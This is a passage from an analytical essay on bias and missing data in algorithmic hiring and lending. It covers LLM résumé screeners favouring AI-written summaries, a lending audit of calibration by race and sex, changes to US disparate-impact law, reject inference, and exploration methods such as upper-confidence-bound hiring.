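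Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates appeared twice, once with their own summary and once with one written by the evaluating model, and the model chose four of the ten résumés for interview. On average across three models, résumés with the machine-written summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Real applicants do not compete against copies of themselves, so the advantage may differ in size in practice.

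In one countermeasure, similar to deleting a column from the data, the researchers told the evaluating model not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the text. The gap fell from 79% to 30% for LLaMA-3.3-70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. A majority vote with the two smallest models did better, reducing the gap to between 23% and 30%. However, adding two voters who chose at random would also halve any such gap, so the reduction does not prove that the panel chooses better candidates.

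All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and the much newer ones employers now have may show less of this bias. Writing style reveals which tool an applicant used, if any. A bias against people who write their own résumés would be easy to miss, because a check that compares only men with women, or Black with white applicants, would not find it.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

Lending provides better evidence on blinding, because lenders eventually learn who repaid. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited an American online lender whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025). Their main dataset covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and included the monthly repayments and every input to the lender's risk model.

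The lender is not allowed to ask applicants for their race or sex, so an auditor has to infer them. The lender's platform estimated race from surnames and places of residence, using a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and estimated sex from first names. Auditors thus depend on the same kind of proxies they worry about in a lender's model. Errors in these estimates tend to make differences between groups look smaller. If two groups of equal size default at 14% and 10%, and the method assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates will be 13.2% and 10.8%. Coots and colleagues warn that the true disparities may be larger than the ones they report.

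They compared profits first, because default rates can mislead. A lender with perfectly accurate risk scores that accepts everyone below a 10% risk will still see more defaults in a group that has more members just below 10%. But if it sets interest rates to match risk, it should earn about the same return on every group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which means Black borrowers were paying too little relative to their risk. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%, so women were paying too much relative to their risk.

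Two other plausible explanations do not fit the evidence well. This lender deliberately seeks higher returns on riskier loans, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, so that policy should have made their loans earn more. If these borrowers were instead better at shopping around, the gaps should have disappeared when the researchers simulated a market in which everyone took the first offer, but they remained.

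The more likely cause is miscalibration. The lender withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a blind model from the same inputs. The model was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The lender's prices fit this pattern because, at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

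When the researchers added the estimates of race and sex, the model became well calibrated for every group. Its AUC went from 0.665 to 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error, although the two models distribute their errors very differently. (The race estimates depend partly on where people live, so some of what they added may be information about neighbourhoods.)

In a simulation, the model with race and sex approved 3 percentage points fewer Black applicants and 1.5 points more women. Average interest rates rose by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. The audit did not test whether the lender's real approval decisions were fair. A lender could refuse qualified minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans correctly and still pass a test based on profit.

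### What blinding and removing features cost

People usually object that removing informative features makes a model less accurate and can hurt the people the removal is meant to protect. The debt example shows both problems. Suppose the lender drops debt because it is more common in group B. If the groups are the same size, everyone gets a score of 6.8%. With a ceiling of 8%, the lender accepts everybody, and half of its loans to group B go to people with a 12% chance of default. With a ceiling of 6%, it refuses everybody, including the half of group B whose risk is 4% and who would have got loans before.

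The audit supports the objection in the case of women, who paid more because the model could not take their sex into account. Black borrowers, on average, got cheaper credit than their risk warranted, which helps those who repay but may hurt those who took on a loan that an accurate score would have denied them. The pattern probably extends beyond one company. Coots and colleagues cite other research in which credit scores underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, and scores for subprime credit and criminal reoffending overestimated the risk of women.

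The objection is much weaker when the label is biased. If recruiters in a case like Amazon's had unfairly preferred men, dropping the women's club from the model would only make it worse at predicting their unfair decisions. Putting sex back in would be worse, because the model would then give every woman a score of 15%, rather than only half of them. So the case for including group membership is stronger for a model of loan repayment than for one trained on past hiring decisions.

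### Disparate impact in American law

A lender that added race or sex to its model would be breaking the law, whatever its reasons. Courts call basing a decision on a protected characteristic *disparate treatment*. They also recognise *disparate impact*, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. As Coots and colleagues explain, the plaintiff in a disparate impact case must first identify a specific practice that produces a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose, and in credit cases courts have accepted only creditworthiness as such a purpose. Even if the lender shows this, the plaintiff can traditionally win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve the purpose equally well.

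Heavy debt would probably pass this test because it predicts default in both groups, while a feature that predicts only through group membership should fail. The employment gap is a harder case because a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. That could amount to disparate impact, but the most direct correction uses sex and would be disparate treatment. Coots and colleagues note that nobody has yet litigated these questions for algorithmic pricing.

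Federal credit regulators have since abandoned the disparate-impact test. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau argued that the Act does not mention disparate impact and lacks the language about effects that other statutes contain, as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The bureau had never before taken the position that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

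The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Fair-housing groups and two companies had already sued in Washington, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments in that case run until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Unless a court sets the rule aside, a lender whose blind model overcharges women faces less risk of action by federal regulators, while the correction that Coots and colleagues tested remains illegal.

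Employment law gives plaintiffs a firmer basis, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, states the disparate-impact test in its text. The leading case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's customers and was rejected for all of them, in some cases within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. They also allege that Workday trains its software on data about employers' existing workers, which Workday disputes.

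Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed. In 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead, as Law360 reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs now want to represent applicants nationwide, potentially millions of people.

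Workday opposed this in November 2026, in filings that Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. It argues that its customers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on the disputed features as from 112 that had. This argument relies on the plaintiffs' own statements about what happened to them, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of rejection rates would be. Workday also notes that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates, and Lin will hear arguments about the group claims on March 9, 2027.

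## Selective labels: learning only from people who were accepted

The third premise is that people with recorded outcomes represent the people the model will decide about. This necessarily fails in lending, because a bank learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Outcomes that exist only for cases that received a certain decision are called *selective labels*. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that courts have the same problem, since they learn whether a defendant would miss his hearing only if a judge releases him.

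Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem in 2017. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) summarises their argument that any test of a decision rule against the outcomes of the cases it accepted is systematically biased. A lender's held-out test has this flaw because it covers only approved loans, while the model will score every applicant.

The lender can also see only one of its two kinds of mistake. Its accounts show which borrowers defaulted, but its records don't distinguish rejected applicants who would have repaid from those who would have defaulted.

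### How much the missing outcomes could matter

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, the bank approves 60, and 3 of those default. The default rate among borrowers is 5%. If the bank had approved everyone, the rate would have been

P(default) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × P(default | rejected),

and the last term could be anything from 0 to 1. The default rate among all applicants therefore lies between 3% and 43%. The width of this range always equals the share of applicants the bank rejected, so a million more applications would not narrow it.

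Recall is even less certain. By rejecting 40 people, the bank in effect predicted that they would default. If d of them would have defaulted, its recall is d / (d + 3), which ranges from 0% if all 40 would have repaid to 93% if none would have. The bank cannot tell from its own records where in that range its recall falls.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) gives figures for a German bank and for LendingClub, an American online lending platform that publishes data on the applications it declines.

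| | Applications | Loans | Defaults | Default rate among borrowers | Possible rate among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 100 | 60 | 3 | 5.0% | 3% to 43% |
| German bank | 9,780 | 4,000 | 169 | 4.2% | 1.7% to 60.8% |
| LendingClub, 2014 | 1,839,397 | 223,102 | 41,161 | 18.4% | 2.2% to 90.1% |

Missing outcomes can also reverse a comparison between models. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, imagines a population in which outcomes are recorded for only a quarter of the people, and half of that quarter had the outcome. A model that predicts the outcome for everybody and a model that predicts it for nobody each get half of the recorded cases wrong. If nobody in the other three quarters had the outcome, the first model is wrong for 87.5% of the population and the second for 12.5%. If everybody in those three quarters had it, the two error rates swap.

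The extremes are not very plausible. Mansouri narrows the range by limiting how far the odds of the outcome may differ between recorded and unrecorded cases with the same features. If all 100 applicants have the same features, and the odds of default among the rejected are between half and twice those among borrowers, the overall default rate is between 4.0% and 6.8%. If the limit is a factor of four instead of two, the rate is between 3.5% and 10.0%. But the bank cannot estimate the right factor from its own records, so it has to justify its choice with other evidence.

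The most direct evidence comes from the few lenders that have approved people at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans Monedo had approved in the usual way.

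Monedo normally approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. If conditions were similar for both sets of loans, the figures imply that about 73% to 84% of the people it normally rejected would have failed to repay. So most of its refusals were right, but about 16% to 27% of the people it turned away would have repaid.

### When borrowers are a poor guide to rejected applicants

How much a lender can learn about rejected applicants from its borrowers depends on how it decided whom to accept. If it used only recorded features, borrowers and rejected applicants with the same features should default at the same rate. Statisticians call the rejected applicants' unseen outcomes *missing at random*, a confusing name because the lender's decisions were not random. In this case a model can learn the correct risk for every type of applicant that the lender has accepted often enough.

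The inference fails if a loan officer used information that is missing from the records. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants with good model scores whom staff reject by hand because of a county court judgment. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, but 20 of them have a court judgment that the records omit. Six of those 20 would default, and so would 4 of the other 80. The officer rejects the 20, so the bank sees 4 defaults on 80 loans and the model learns a risk of 5%. The held-out test also shows 5%. If the bank then stops using the officer and approves everyone with this score, 10% of them default. Banasik and Crook (2005) trace the problem to such an omitted variable in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*.

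Complete records are not enough if the lender never accepts certain types of applicant. In 2014 the lowest credit score on any loan that LendingClub funded was 662, according to Bücker, and 66% of the applications it declined were below that. A lender could use these loans to estimate how people with a score of 600 would repay only by assuming that the pattern above 662 continues below it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail under selective labels even when no information is hidden. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing labels. That is reasonable if the experts are right about those cases, but they might also agree because they share a prejudice.

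*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data yield only a range for a model's performance if decision-makers may have seen information that isn't in the records. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume that outcomes are missing at random and that every type of person had some chance of being accepted.

### Reject inference and its assumptions

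Credit analysts have tried for decades to make up for the missing data with *reject inference*, which means guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans and training on those guesses. In many versions, the analyst trains a first model on borrowers, uses it to score the rejected applicants, converts the scores into labels, and trains a final model on both groups.

The versions differ mainly in how they convert the scores into labels. In *hard cutoff augmentation*, the analyst labels everyone above a certain score as a defaulter and everyone below it as a repayer. *Parceling* allows for the possibility that rejected applicants are riskier than their scores suggest. If borrowers in some range of scores default at 10%, and the analyst judges that rejected applicants in that range are twice as risky, the analyst labels a random 20% of those applicants as defaulters.

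*Reweighting* gives more weight to borrowers who resemble rejected applicants, without adding any labels. If a bank accepted one in ten applicants of some type, each of those borrowers counts as ten people. The method becomes unreliable when the bank accepted very few applicants of a type. The German bank approved 63.4% of existing customers who applied but only 6.5% of new ones, and Bücker calculates that one borrower would have had to represent 307 applicants. After weighting, the 4,000 loans carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

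The *Heckman model*, which the economist James Heckman introduced in 1979, is designed for cases where the people making decisions used information missing from the data. It estimates the approval decision and the outcome together, then corrects for selection using the correlation between the parts of each that the recorded variables don't explain.

Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more cautious procedure, *bias-aware self-learning*. They first set aside rejected applicants who are very unlike any borrower, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are almost identical to borrowers, because they add little. A simple model then labels only the applicants with the highest and lowest scores, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The procedure repeats until the estimated performance stops improving. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo,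 2025) similarly proposes labelling only the rejected applicants closest to the known cases.

Kozodoi and colleagues tried these methods on Monedo's data and tested the resulting models on the randomly approved loans. The last column shows what share of loans would go bad if the lender approved the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the model rated safest.

| Method | What it assumes | AUC | Bad loans |
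|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | Borrowers are a good enough guide | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | None of them would have repaid | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | A model of borrowers also scores rejected applicants correctly | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | The analyst knows how much riskier they are | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | The lender used only recorded features and accepted some people of every type | 0.804 | 23.5% |
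| Heckman model | Unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | The most confident guesses are mostly right | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the methods make hardly any difference. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter makes the model noticeably worse, even though most of them probably would have defaulted, because the model then largely learns to imitate the lender's old decisions. The new procedure does best, with 1.8 percentage points fewer bad loans than a model that ignores rejected applicants. However, the people who developed it also ran the comparison, using data from a single company. In their simulations, it recovered only about a quarter of the loss caused by the missing outcomes, and it helped mainly when the lender accepted fewer than one applicant in five.

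These results fit the long-running disagreement that *Reject Inference* (2025) describes, in which some researchers attribute any benefit to chance and others report moderate gains. Crook and Banasik tested the underlying assumption in 2004 and, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, found that it held only under narrow conditions.

### Testing a model on people it would reject

The missing outcomes did more harm to the tests than to the models. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model on Monedo's borrowers alone, the AUC was typically off by 0.12. In a simulation where they knew every outcome, they estimated from borrowers alone that 1.4% of the model's approved loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21%.

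Their remedy is to include rejected applicants in the test with simulated outcomes. For each rejected applicant, a computer draws "default" or "repaid" at random, using the risk score from the lender's existing model as the probability of default. It then calculates the AUC or any other metric on borrowers and rejected applicants together, repeats both steps many times and averages the results. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01, and the error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

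The method depends on the old scores being roughly right for people the lender has never accepted. In the example of 100 applicants, if the old model gives the 40 rejected people an average risk of 20%, the draws will produce about 8 defaults among them, for an overall default rate of 11%. If their true average risk is 40%, the overall rate is really about 19%, and repeating the draws will not reveal the error. Kozodoi and colleagues found, however, that even badly distorted scores gave better estimates than leaving rejected applicants out. This is plausible because leaving them out amounts to assuming that they are just like the applicants who were accepted.

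Using typical American loan sizes and interest rates, they estimated that their training method would earn a lender up to 2.1 cents more per dollar lent, and that using the better test to decide how many applicants to approve would earn up to 5.7 cents more. A lender with a limited budget would be wise to fix its tests first.

### Why the data may not contain the answer

Bücker, who co-wrote a 2013 study of the German bank, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion after reanalysing that study. The 2013 study allowed for the possibility that the bank had used hidden information. Correcting for this required a *shadow variable*, a feature that helps to predict repayment but had no influence of its own on approval.

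Such a feature can be very informative. Suppose 60% of borrowers who repaid had lived at their address for years, compared with 20% of those who defaulted, and the bank ignored this when choosing whom to accept. If 40% of the rejected applicants are long-term residents, then half of them would probably have repaid, because an even mixture of repayers and defaulters gives 40%. If the two percentages were 51 and 50 instead, the method would be useless, because raising the share of long-term residents among the rejected from 50% to 51% would change the estimate from none of them repaying to all of them repaying.

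The study had used months at the current address because, of all its features, this one had the weakest relation to approval. Bücker found that it had almost no relation to repayment either. Its test statistic was 0.33, and this kind of method usually requires at least 10. The study had estimated that the odds of approval were 939 times higher for a customer who would repay than for one who would not. Bücker's reanalysis gives a rough 95% range for this figure of 1.6 to about 630,000.

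A different feature would not have solved the problem. A lender that builds the best scorecard it can will use every feature that helps to predict default, so any feature that predicts repayment will also have influenced approvals. The better the lender does this, the less can be learned from its records about the people it turned away. A feature can predict repayment without having influenced approvals only if the scorecard cannot represent its effect. For example, if both very short and very long employment signalled a higher risk of default, a scorecard that can only add or subtract points for each extra year would miss it. Bücker checked six features in LendingClub's 2014 data, and all six had influenced approval.

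### What happens when the lender retrains

So far the model has been trained on one round of approvals. Each time the lender retrains it, the new data covers only people whom a model has already classified as safe.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates simulated this cycle in two papers. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), a simulated bank lends to a representative group of between 6,000 and 60,000 people and trains a model on their repayments. It then draws a new batch of applicants, approves those the model predicts will repay, adds them to its records and retrains the model. The paper also trains a second model on the outcomes of everyone in each batch, including those the bank rejected, to show how much the first is missing.

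The later paper finds that accuracy can improve over the cycle while recall collapses. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, call this an illusion because the lender believes its system is getting better when it is losing the ability to screen out defaulters. They found the pattern with two machine-learning methods and three sets of real loan data. The 2025 paper had found a slight fall in accuracy, so accuracy does not always rise. But there, too, an observer would have seen improvement, since precision held steady or rose and recall went up. (In that paper recall refers to people who repay, so it rises when a model becomes more lenient.)

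Accuracy can rise while recall falls. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 600 are low-risk and 5% of them would default, while 400 are high-risk and 30% of them would default. The first model predicts that all 400 high-risk applicants will default. It is right about 570 of the low-risk group and 120 of the high-risk group, so its accuracy is 69%. It catches 120 of the 150 defaulters, so its recall is 80%. The lender then makes loans only to the low-risk group. After several rounds, nearly everyone in the records has repaid, and the retrained model predicts that every applicant will repay. Its accuracy on the full 1,000 is 85%, but its recall is zero.

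To prevent this, Scarone and Baeza-Yates have the lender deliberately approve a fraction of the applicants it would otherwise reject and record whether they repay. The next section covers this method, called exploration, in general. In their experiments, approving 2% to 5% of these applicants was enough to show how severe the problem was, at almost no cost. In the example, 5% of the high-risk group is 20 people, of whom about 6 would default. The lender could then estimate the group's default rate as between 12% and 54%, a wide range but much better than no estimate. With ten times as many applicants, it could narrow the range to about 24% to 37%.

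A manager who judged the experiment by accuracy would cancel it. Exploration keeps high-risk borrowers in the records, so the model continues to flag people like them. Flagging a group of 400 borrowers, of whom 30% default, produces 120 right predictions and 280 wrong ones. The model that stopped flagging the group therefore scored 85%, while the one that continued scored 69%. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed defaulter and a wrongly flagged repayer, but a lender usually loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan. Scarone and Baeza-Yates also found that accuracy was highest without exploration, while exploration improved the ability to screen out defaulters.

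Their estimate of the cost is probably too low for many lenders. According to the 2025 paper, the three datasets cover people who had already obtained credit, so the applicants the simulated bank rejected are safer than those real banks reject. At Monedo, about three in four of the extra loans would have gone bad.

A model can also become too strict. If it overestimates the risk of some group and the lender stops lending to them, the lender will get no new repayment records from them that could correct the error. When a model is too lenient, the lender loses money on defaults but can learn from them.

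### Following rejected applicants elsewhere

Lenders have some ways to learn about people they reject without lending to them. Many rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, and credit bureaus keep records of those loans. *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques* (Gregory and Etimova, 2013), a presentation by the credit bureau Experian, lists using these records, or "bureau referencing", among the standard techniques.

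Suppose 15 of the 40 rejected applicants get a loan elsewhere and 3 of them default. If they would have behaved the same way at the first bank, the possible range for the default rate among all 100 applicants narrows from 3–43% to 6–31%. A bank that has to pay for these records can choose which ones to look up. Mansouri hid known repayments in a set of loan data and then revealed about 16% of them. Choosing the most informative ones removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's large errors, while choosing the same number at random removed 16%.

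However, the 15 people are also a selected group, because another lender judged them acceptable. The remaining 25 are probably riskier, and their outcomes are still missing. The loans may also differ in size and interest rate, and a high rate can itself cause a default (see the section on self-fulfilling predictions).

Another approach, used by Lakkaraju and colleagues, is to estimate the missing outcomes by comparing strict decision-makers with lenient ones. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to two loan officers at random, 100 to each. The strict officer approves 60, and 3 default. The lenient officer approves 80, and 7 default. Since the two groups of applicants should be alike, the default rate among all applicants is between 7% and 27%, depending on how many of the 20 people the lenient officer rejected would have defaulted. If the lenient officer also approves everyone the strict one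 would have approved, the 20 extra borrowers account for the 4 extra defaults, so people just below the strict officer's standard default at about 20%.

That last step fails if the officers disagree about who is risky and not just about how much risk to take. If the bank sends difficult cases to its most experienced officer, the two groups are not comparable. The comparison also gives no information about the 20 people whom even the lenient officer rejects. It requires decision-makers who disagree, which an automated lender may not have. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, and at LendingClub in 2014 nobody with a score below 662 got a loan.

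## Exploration: learning about applicants the model would turn away

*Exploration* means accepting some cases that a model is unsure of or would reject, in order to learn their outcomes. In the credit simulations described above, accepting 2% to 5% of would-be rejects was enough to reveal the problem. Employers also lack outcomes for the applicants they turn away, because they find out whether an applicant is worth hiring only if they offer an interview.

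### Using what is known and finding out more

A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. If the gambler puts a coin into the machine that has paid best so far, that coin can't be used to test another. Computer scientists call this a *bandit problem*, after the "one-armed bandit", and they call playing the machine that seems best *exploitation*. In a *contextual* bandit problem, the decision-maker sees some information, such as a résumé, before each choice.

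Pure exploitation can leave a mistaken estimate uncorrected. Suppose an employer has interviewed hundreds of business graduates and hired 25% of them, but has interviewed only four theatre graduates. It would hire 30% of theatre graduates if it interviewed them all, but there is a 24% chance that it rejected all four. If it did, a simple model will estimate the group's hiring rate at zero, and the employer will never interview another theatre graduate.

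In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) call this trap "perpetual underestimation". In their model, unprejudiced firms hire one worker each, share their records and always choose the candidate who looks best. They measure the damage by *regret*, the total shortfall in skill compared with firms that knew from the start how to interpret every group's applications. If two equally skilled groups are the same size, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so the average loss per hire shrinks toward zero. If one group is smaller, expected regret grows in proportion to the number of hires, so the average loss per hire does not approach zero.

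Exploration is not always necessary. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that a purely exploiting rule can do as well in the long run as rules that explore, provided people vary enough that each option keeps receiving a wide mix of them. For example, some theatre graduates might get interviews anyway because of their work experience. Bastani and colleagues suggest exploring only once the data show too little of this variety.

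A fixed cut-off can reduce the variety of applicants a lender accepts. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) consider a lender whose rule wrongly excludes some type of creditworthy applicant. They prove that if the lender chooses the new rule that performs best on its own records, it may continue to exclude those applicants. They propose making decisions partly random, so that every type of applicant has some chance of acceptance.

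### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Accepting applicants purely at random uses up many places on people about whom there is little left to learn. The more selective *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) rule ranks applicants by the model's prediction plus a bonus for uncertainty.

Suppose the model gives Ruth, who resembles hundreds of past interviewees, a 0.30 chance of being a successful hire, with an uncertainty of 0.02. Her score is 0.32. The model gives Clara a 0.27 chance, but her background is unusual, so the uncertainty is 0.08. Her score is 0.35, so she gets the interview.

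The bonus shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of similar cases. Once the employer has interviewed four times as many people like Clara, the uncertainty about them falls to about 0.04. If the model still predicts 0.27 for them, they score 0.31 and fall behind people like Ruth. If the prediction has risen to 0.33, they rank ahead of people like Ruth even without the bonus.

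### A test on 88,666 job applications

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tried this rule on the applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters see only what applicants submit online, and they reject 95% of applicants at this stage. The company hires about 10% of those it interviews.

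Li and colleagues compared two algorithms that start from the same model. It estimates the chance that the company would hire an applicant after an interview. They trained it on the 2,617 people the company had interviewed from the 2016 and 2017 applications, and its AUC was 0.64. The standard algorithm selects the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring algorithm selects those with the highest value of

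p̂(x) + 1.96 · √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)),

where p̂(x) is the estimate for someone with features x, x̄ is the average of the features, and V is a matrix that records how much the features vary in the training data. The bonus is largest for people who are unusual in ways the training data rarely covers. If the only feature were a degree that 5% of people hold, those people would get 19 times the bonus of everyone else. The multiplier of 1.96 makes the total roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval.

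Both algorithms then worked through the 39,947 applications from January 2018 onwards, selecting as many people as the recruiters had and retraining after every 100 applications. But the company had interviewed only 2,275 of these applicants, so nobody knows how most of the algorithms' choices would have fared. Li and colleagues handled the missing outcomes in three ways.

The researchers first studied applicants the company had interviewed, and built a model that imitated the recruiters' preferences. Among applicants on whom this model and the standard algorithm disagreed, the company had hired 5% to 8% of those the recruiter model favoured and 17% to 20% of those the algorithm favoured. The exploring algorithm did about as well as the standard one. This comparison could be unfair to the recruiters because it omits any hopeless applicants they had already screened out.

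To cover everyone the algorithms selected, Li and colleagues used reweighting, one of the methods lenders apply to rejected applicants. This method assumes that the recruiters used only recorded features. That is plausible here because the recruiters never met the applicants, though they could see details that were not recorded, such as the exact university.

Their remaining approach compares strict screeners with lenient ones, like the two loan officers in the previous section. The company had assigned applicants to screeners at random. If screeners had been using hidden information well, the applicants chosen by strict screeners should have done better at interview, but they did not. Li and colleagues also examined borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener. The company was more likely to hire those with high scores from either algorithm. In this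 group, the exploring algorithm gave high scores disproportionately to Black and Hispanic applicants, while the standard algorithm gave them disproportionately to others.

The yields for the two algorithms below are the reweighted estimates.

| Who selects | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
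| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

A manager who looked only at the yield would choose the standard algorithm, which at these rates would need about 313 interviews to make 100 hires, compared with 370 for the exploring algorithm and 1,000 for the recruiters. But out of 2,275 interviews, the standard algorithm would give about 96 to Black or Hispanic applicants, and the exploring algorithm about 553. If the standard algorithm underrates some of these applicants, it will collect very little evidence that could correct the mistake. The mistake won't show up in the yield either, because the yield counts only people who got an interview.

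Li and colleagues simulated such a mistake by making Black applicants steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring algorithm responded quickly, and by the end it selected Black applicants almost exclusively. The standard algorithm took much longer to reach that point. When they instead made minority applicants weaker, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number it selected, which a quota would not have done. In the real data, the estimated yields of the two algorithms were nearly identical by the end of the period, although the estimates are noisy.

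### How much the result proves

Being hired is a proxy target, because it depends on the interviewers' opinions and on whether the applicant accepts the offer. Using offers as the label gave similar results, but offers also depend on the interviewers. If they are prejudiced against some group, exploration will supply more records of their prejudice. The company had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period, too few to train a model on. Among the rated employees, both algorithms' scores tended to rise with performance, while the recruiters tended to prefer those who performed worse. Many of these relationships were weak enough to be due to chance.

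The algorithms also never selected anyone for a real interview, so they could learn only from applicants the company had interviewed. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, only those five outcomes could go into the next round of training. With fewer outcomes, uncertainty stays high and the algorithm keeps exploring groups on which it would already have enough data in live use, so the 24.3% may be too high. If the five were also better than the other 45 in ways the data omits, the algorithm would overestimate theatre graduates, though the evidence from the screeners makes this less of a worry. The yields also assume that the company had room for many more hires. With a fixed number of vacancies, stronger candidates would have reduced the number of interviews needed rather than tripled the number of hires.

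Much of the gain in diversity came from giving the algorithm each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, which affected both the predictions and the bonuses. An employer who used these inputs could face a claim of disparate treatment. Without them, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, close to the 13% among applicants, and the yield fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, and the algorithm had given them smaller bonuses because they shared such a common trait.

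Li and colleagues also tried a quota, which made the standard algorithm's selections match the make-up of the applicant pool. The yield fell to about 10%. They attribute this to the need to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch of 100, however strong or weak the batch was. That cannot be the whole explanation, because each batch had about six places, and a 32% yield on the other five would have kept the average near 27% even if the company had hired none of the applicants selected under the quota. The result is therefore weak evidence against quotas in general.

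A live trial would give stronger evidence, and employers can run one. In *Better Together* (2025), 1,108 real applicants completed an interview with an AI, and the researchers randomly chose whose results the recruiters would see. But that trial tested the value of the interview reports, not a rule for exploring. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (2026) applies bandit methods to hiring, but tests them on 250 computer-generated examples.

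### Objections to experimenting on applicants

Exploration costs money now in return for better decisions later. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, exploring at a rate of 8% lowered the score by only about 0.5%, although the comparison left out the full effect on cash collected. The cost can also be large, as at Monedo, where about three-quarters of the extra loans would have gone bad.

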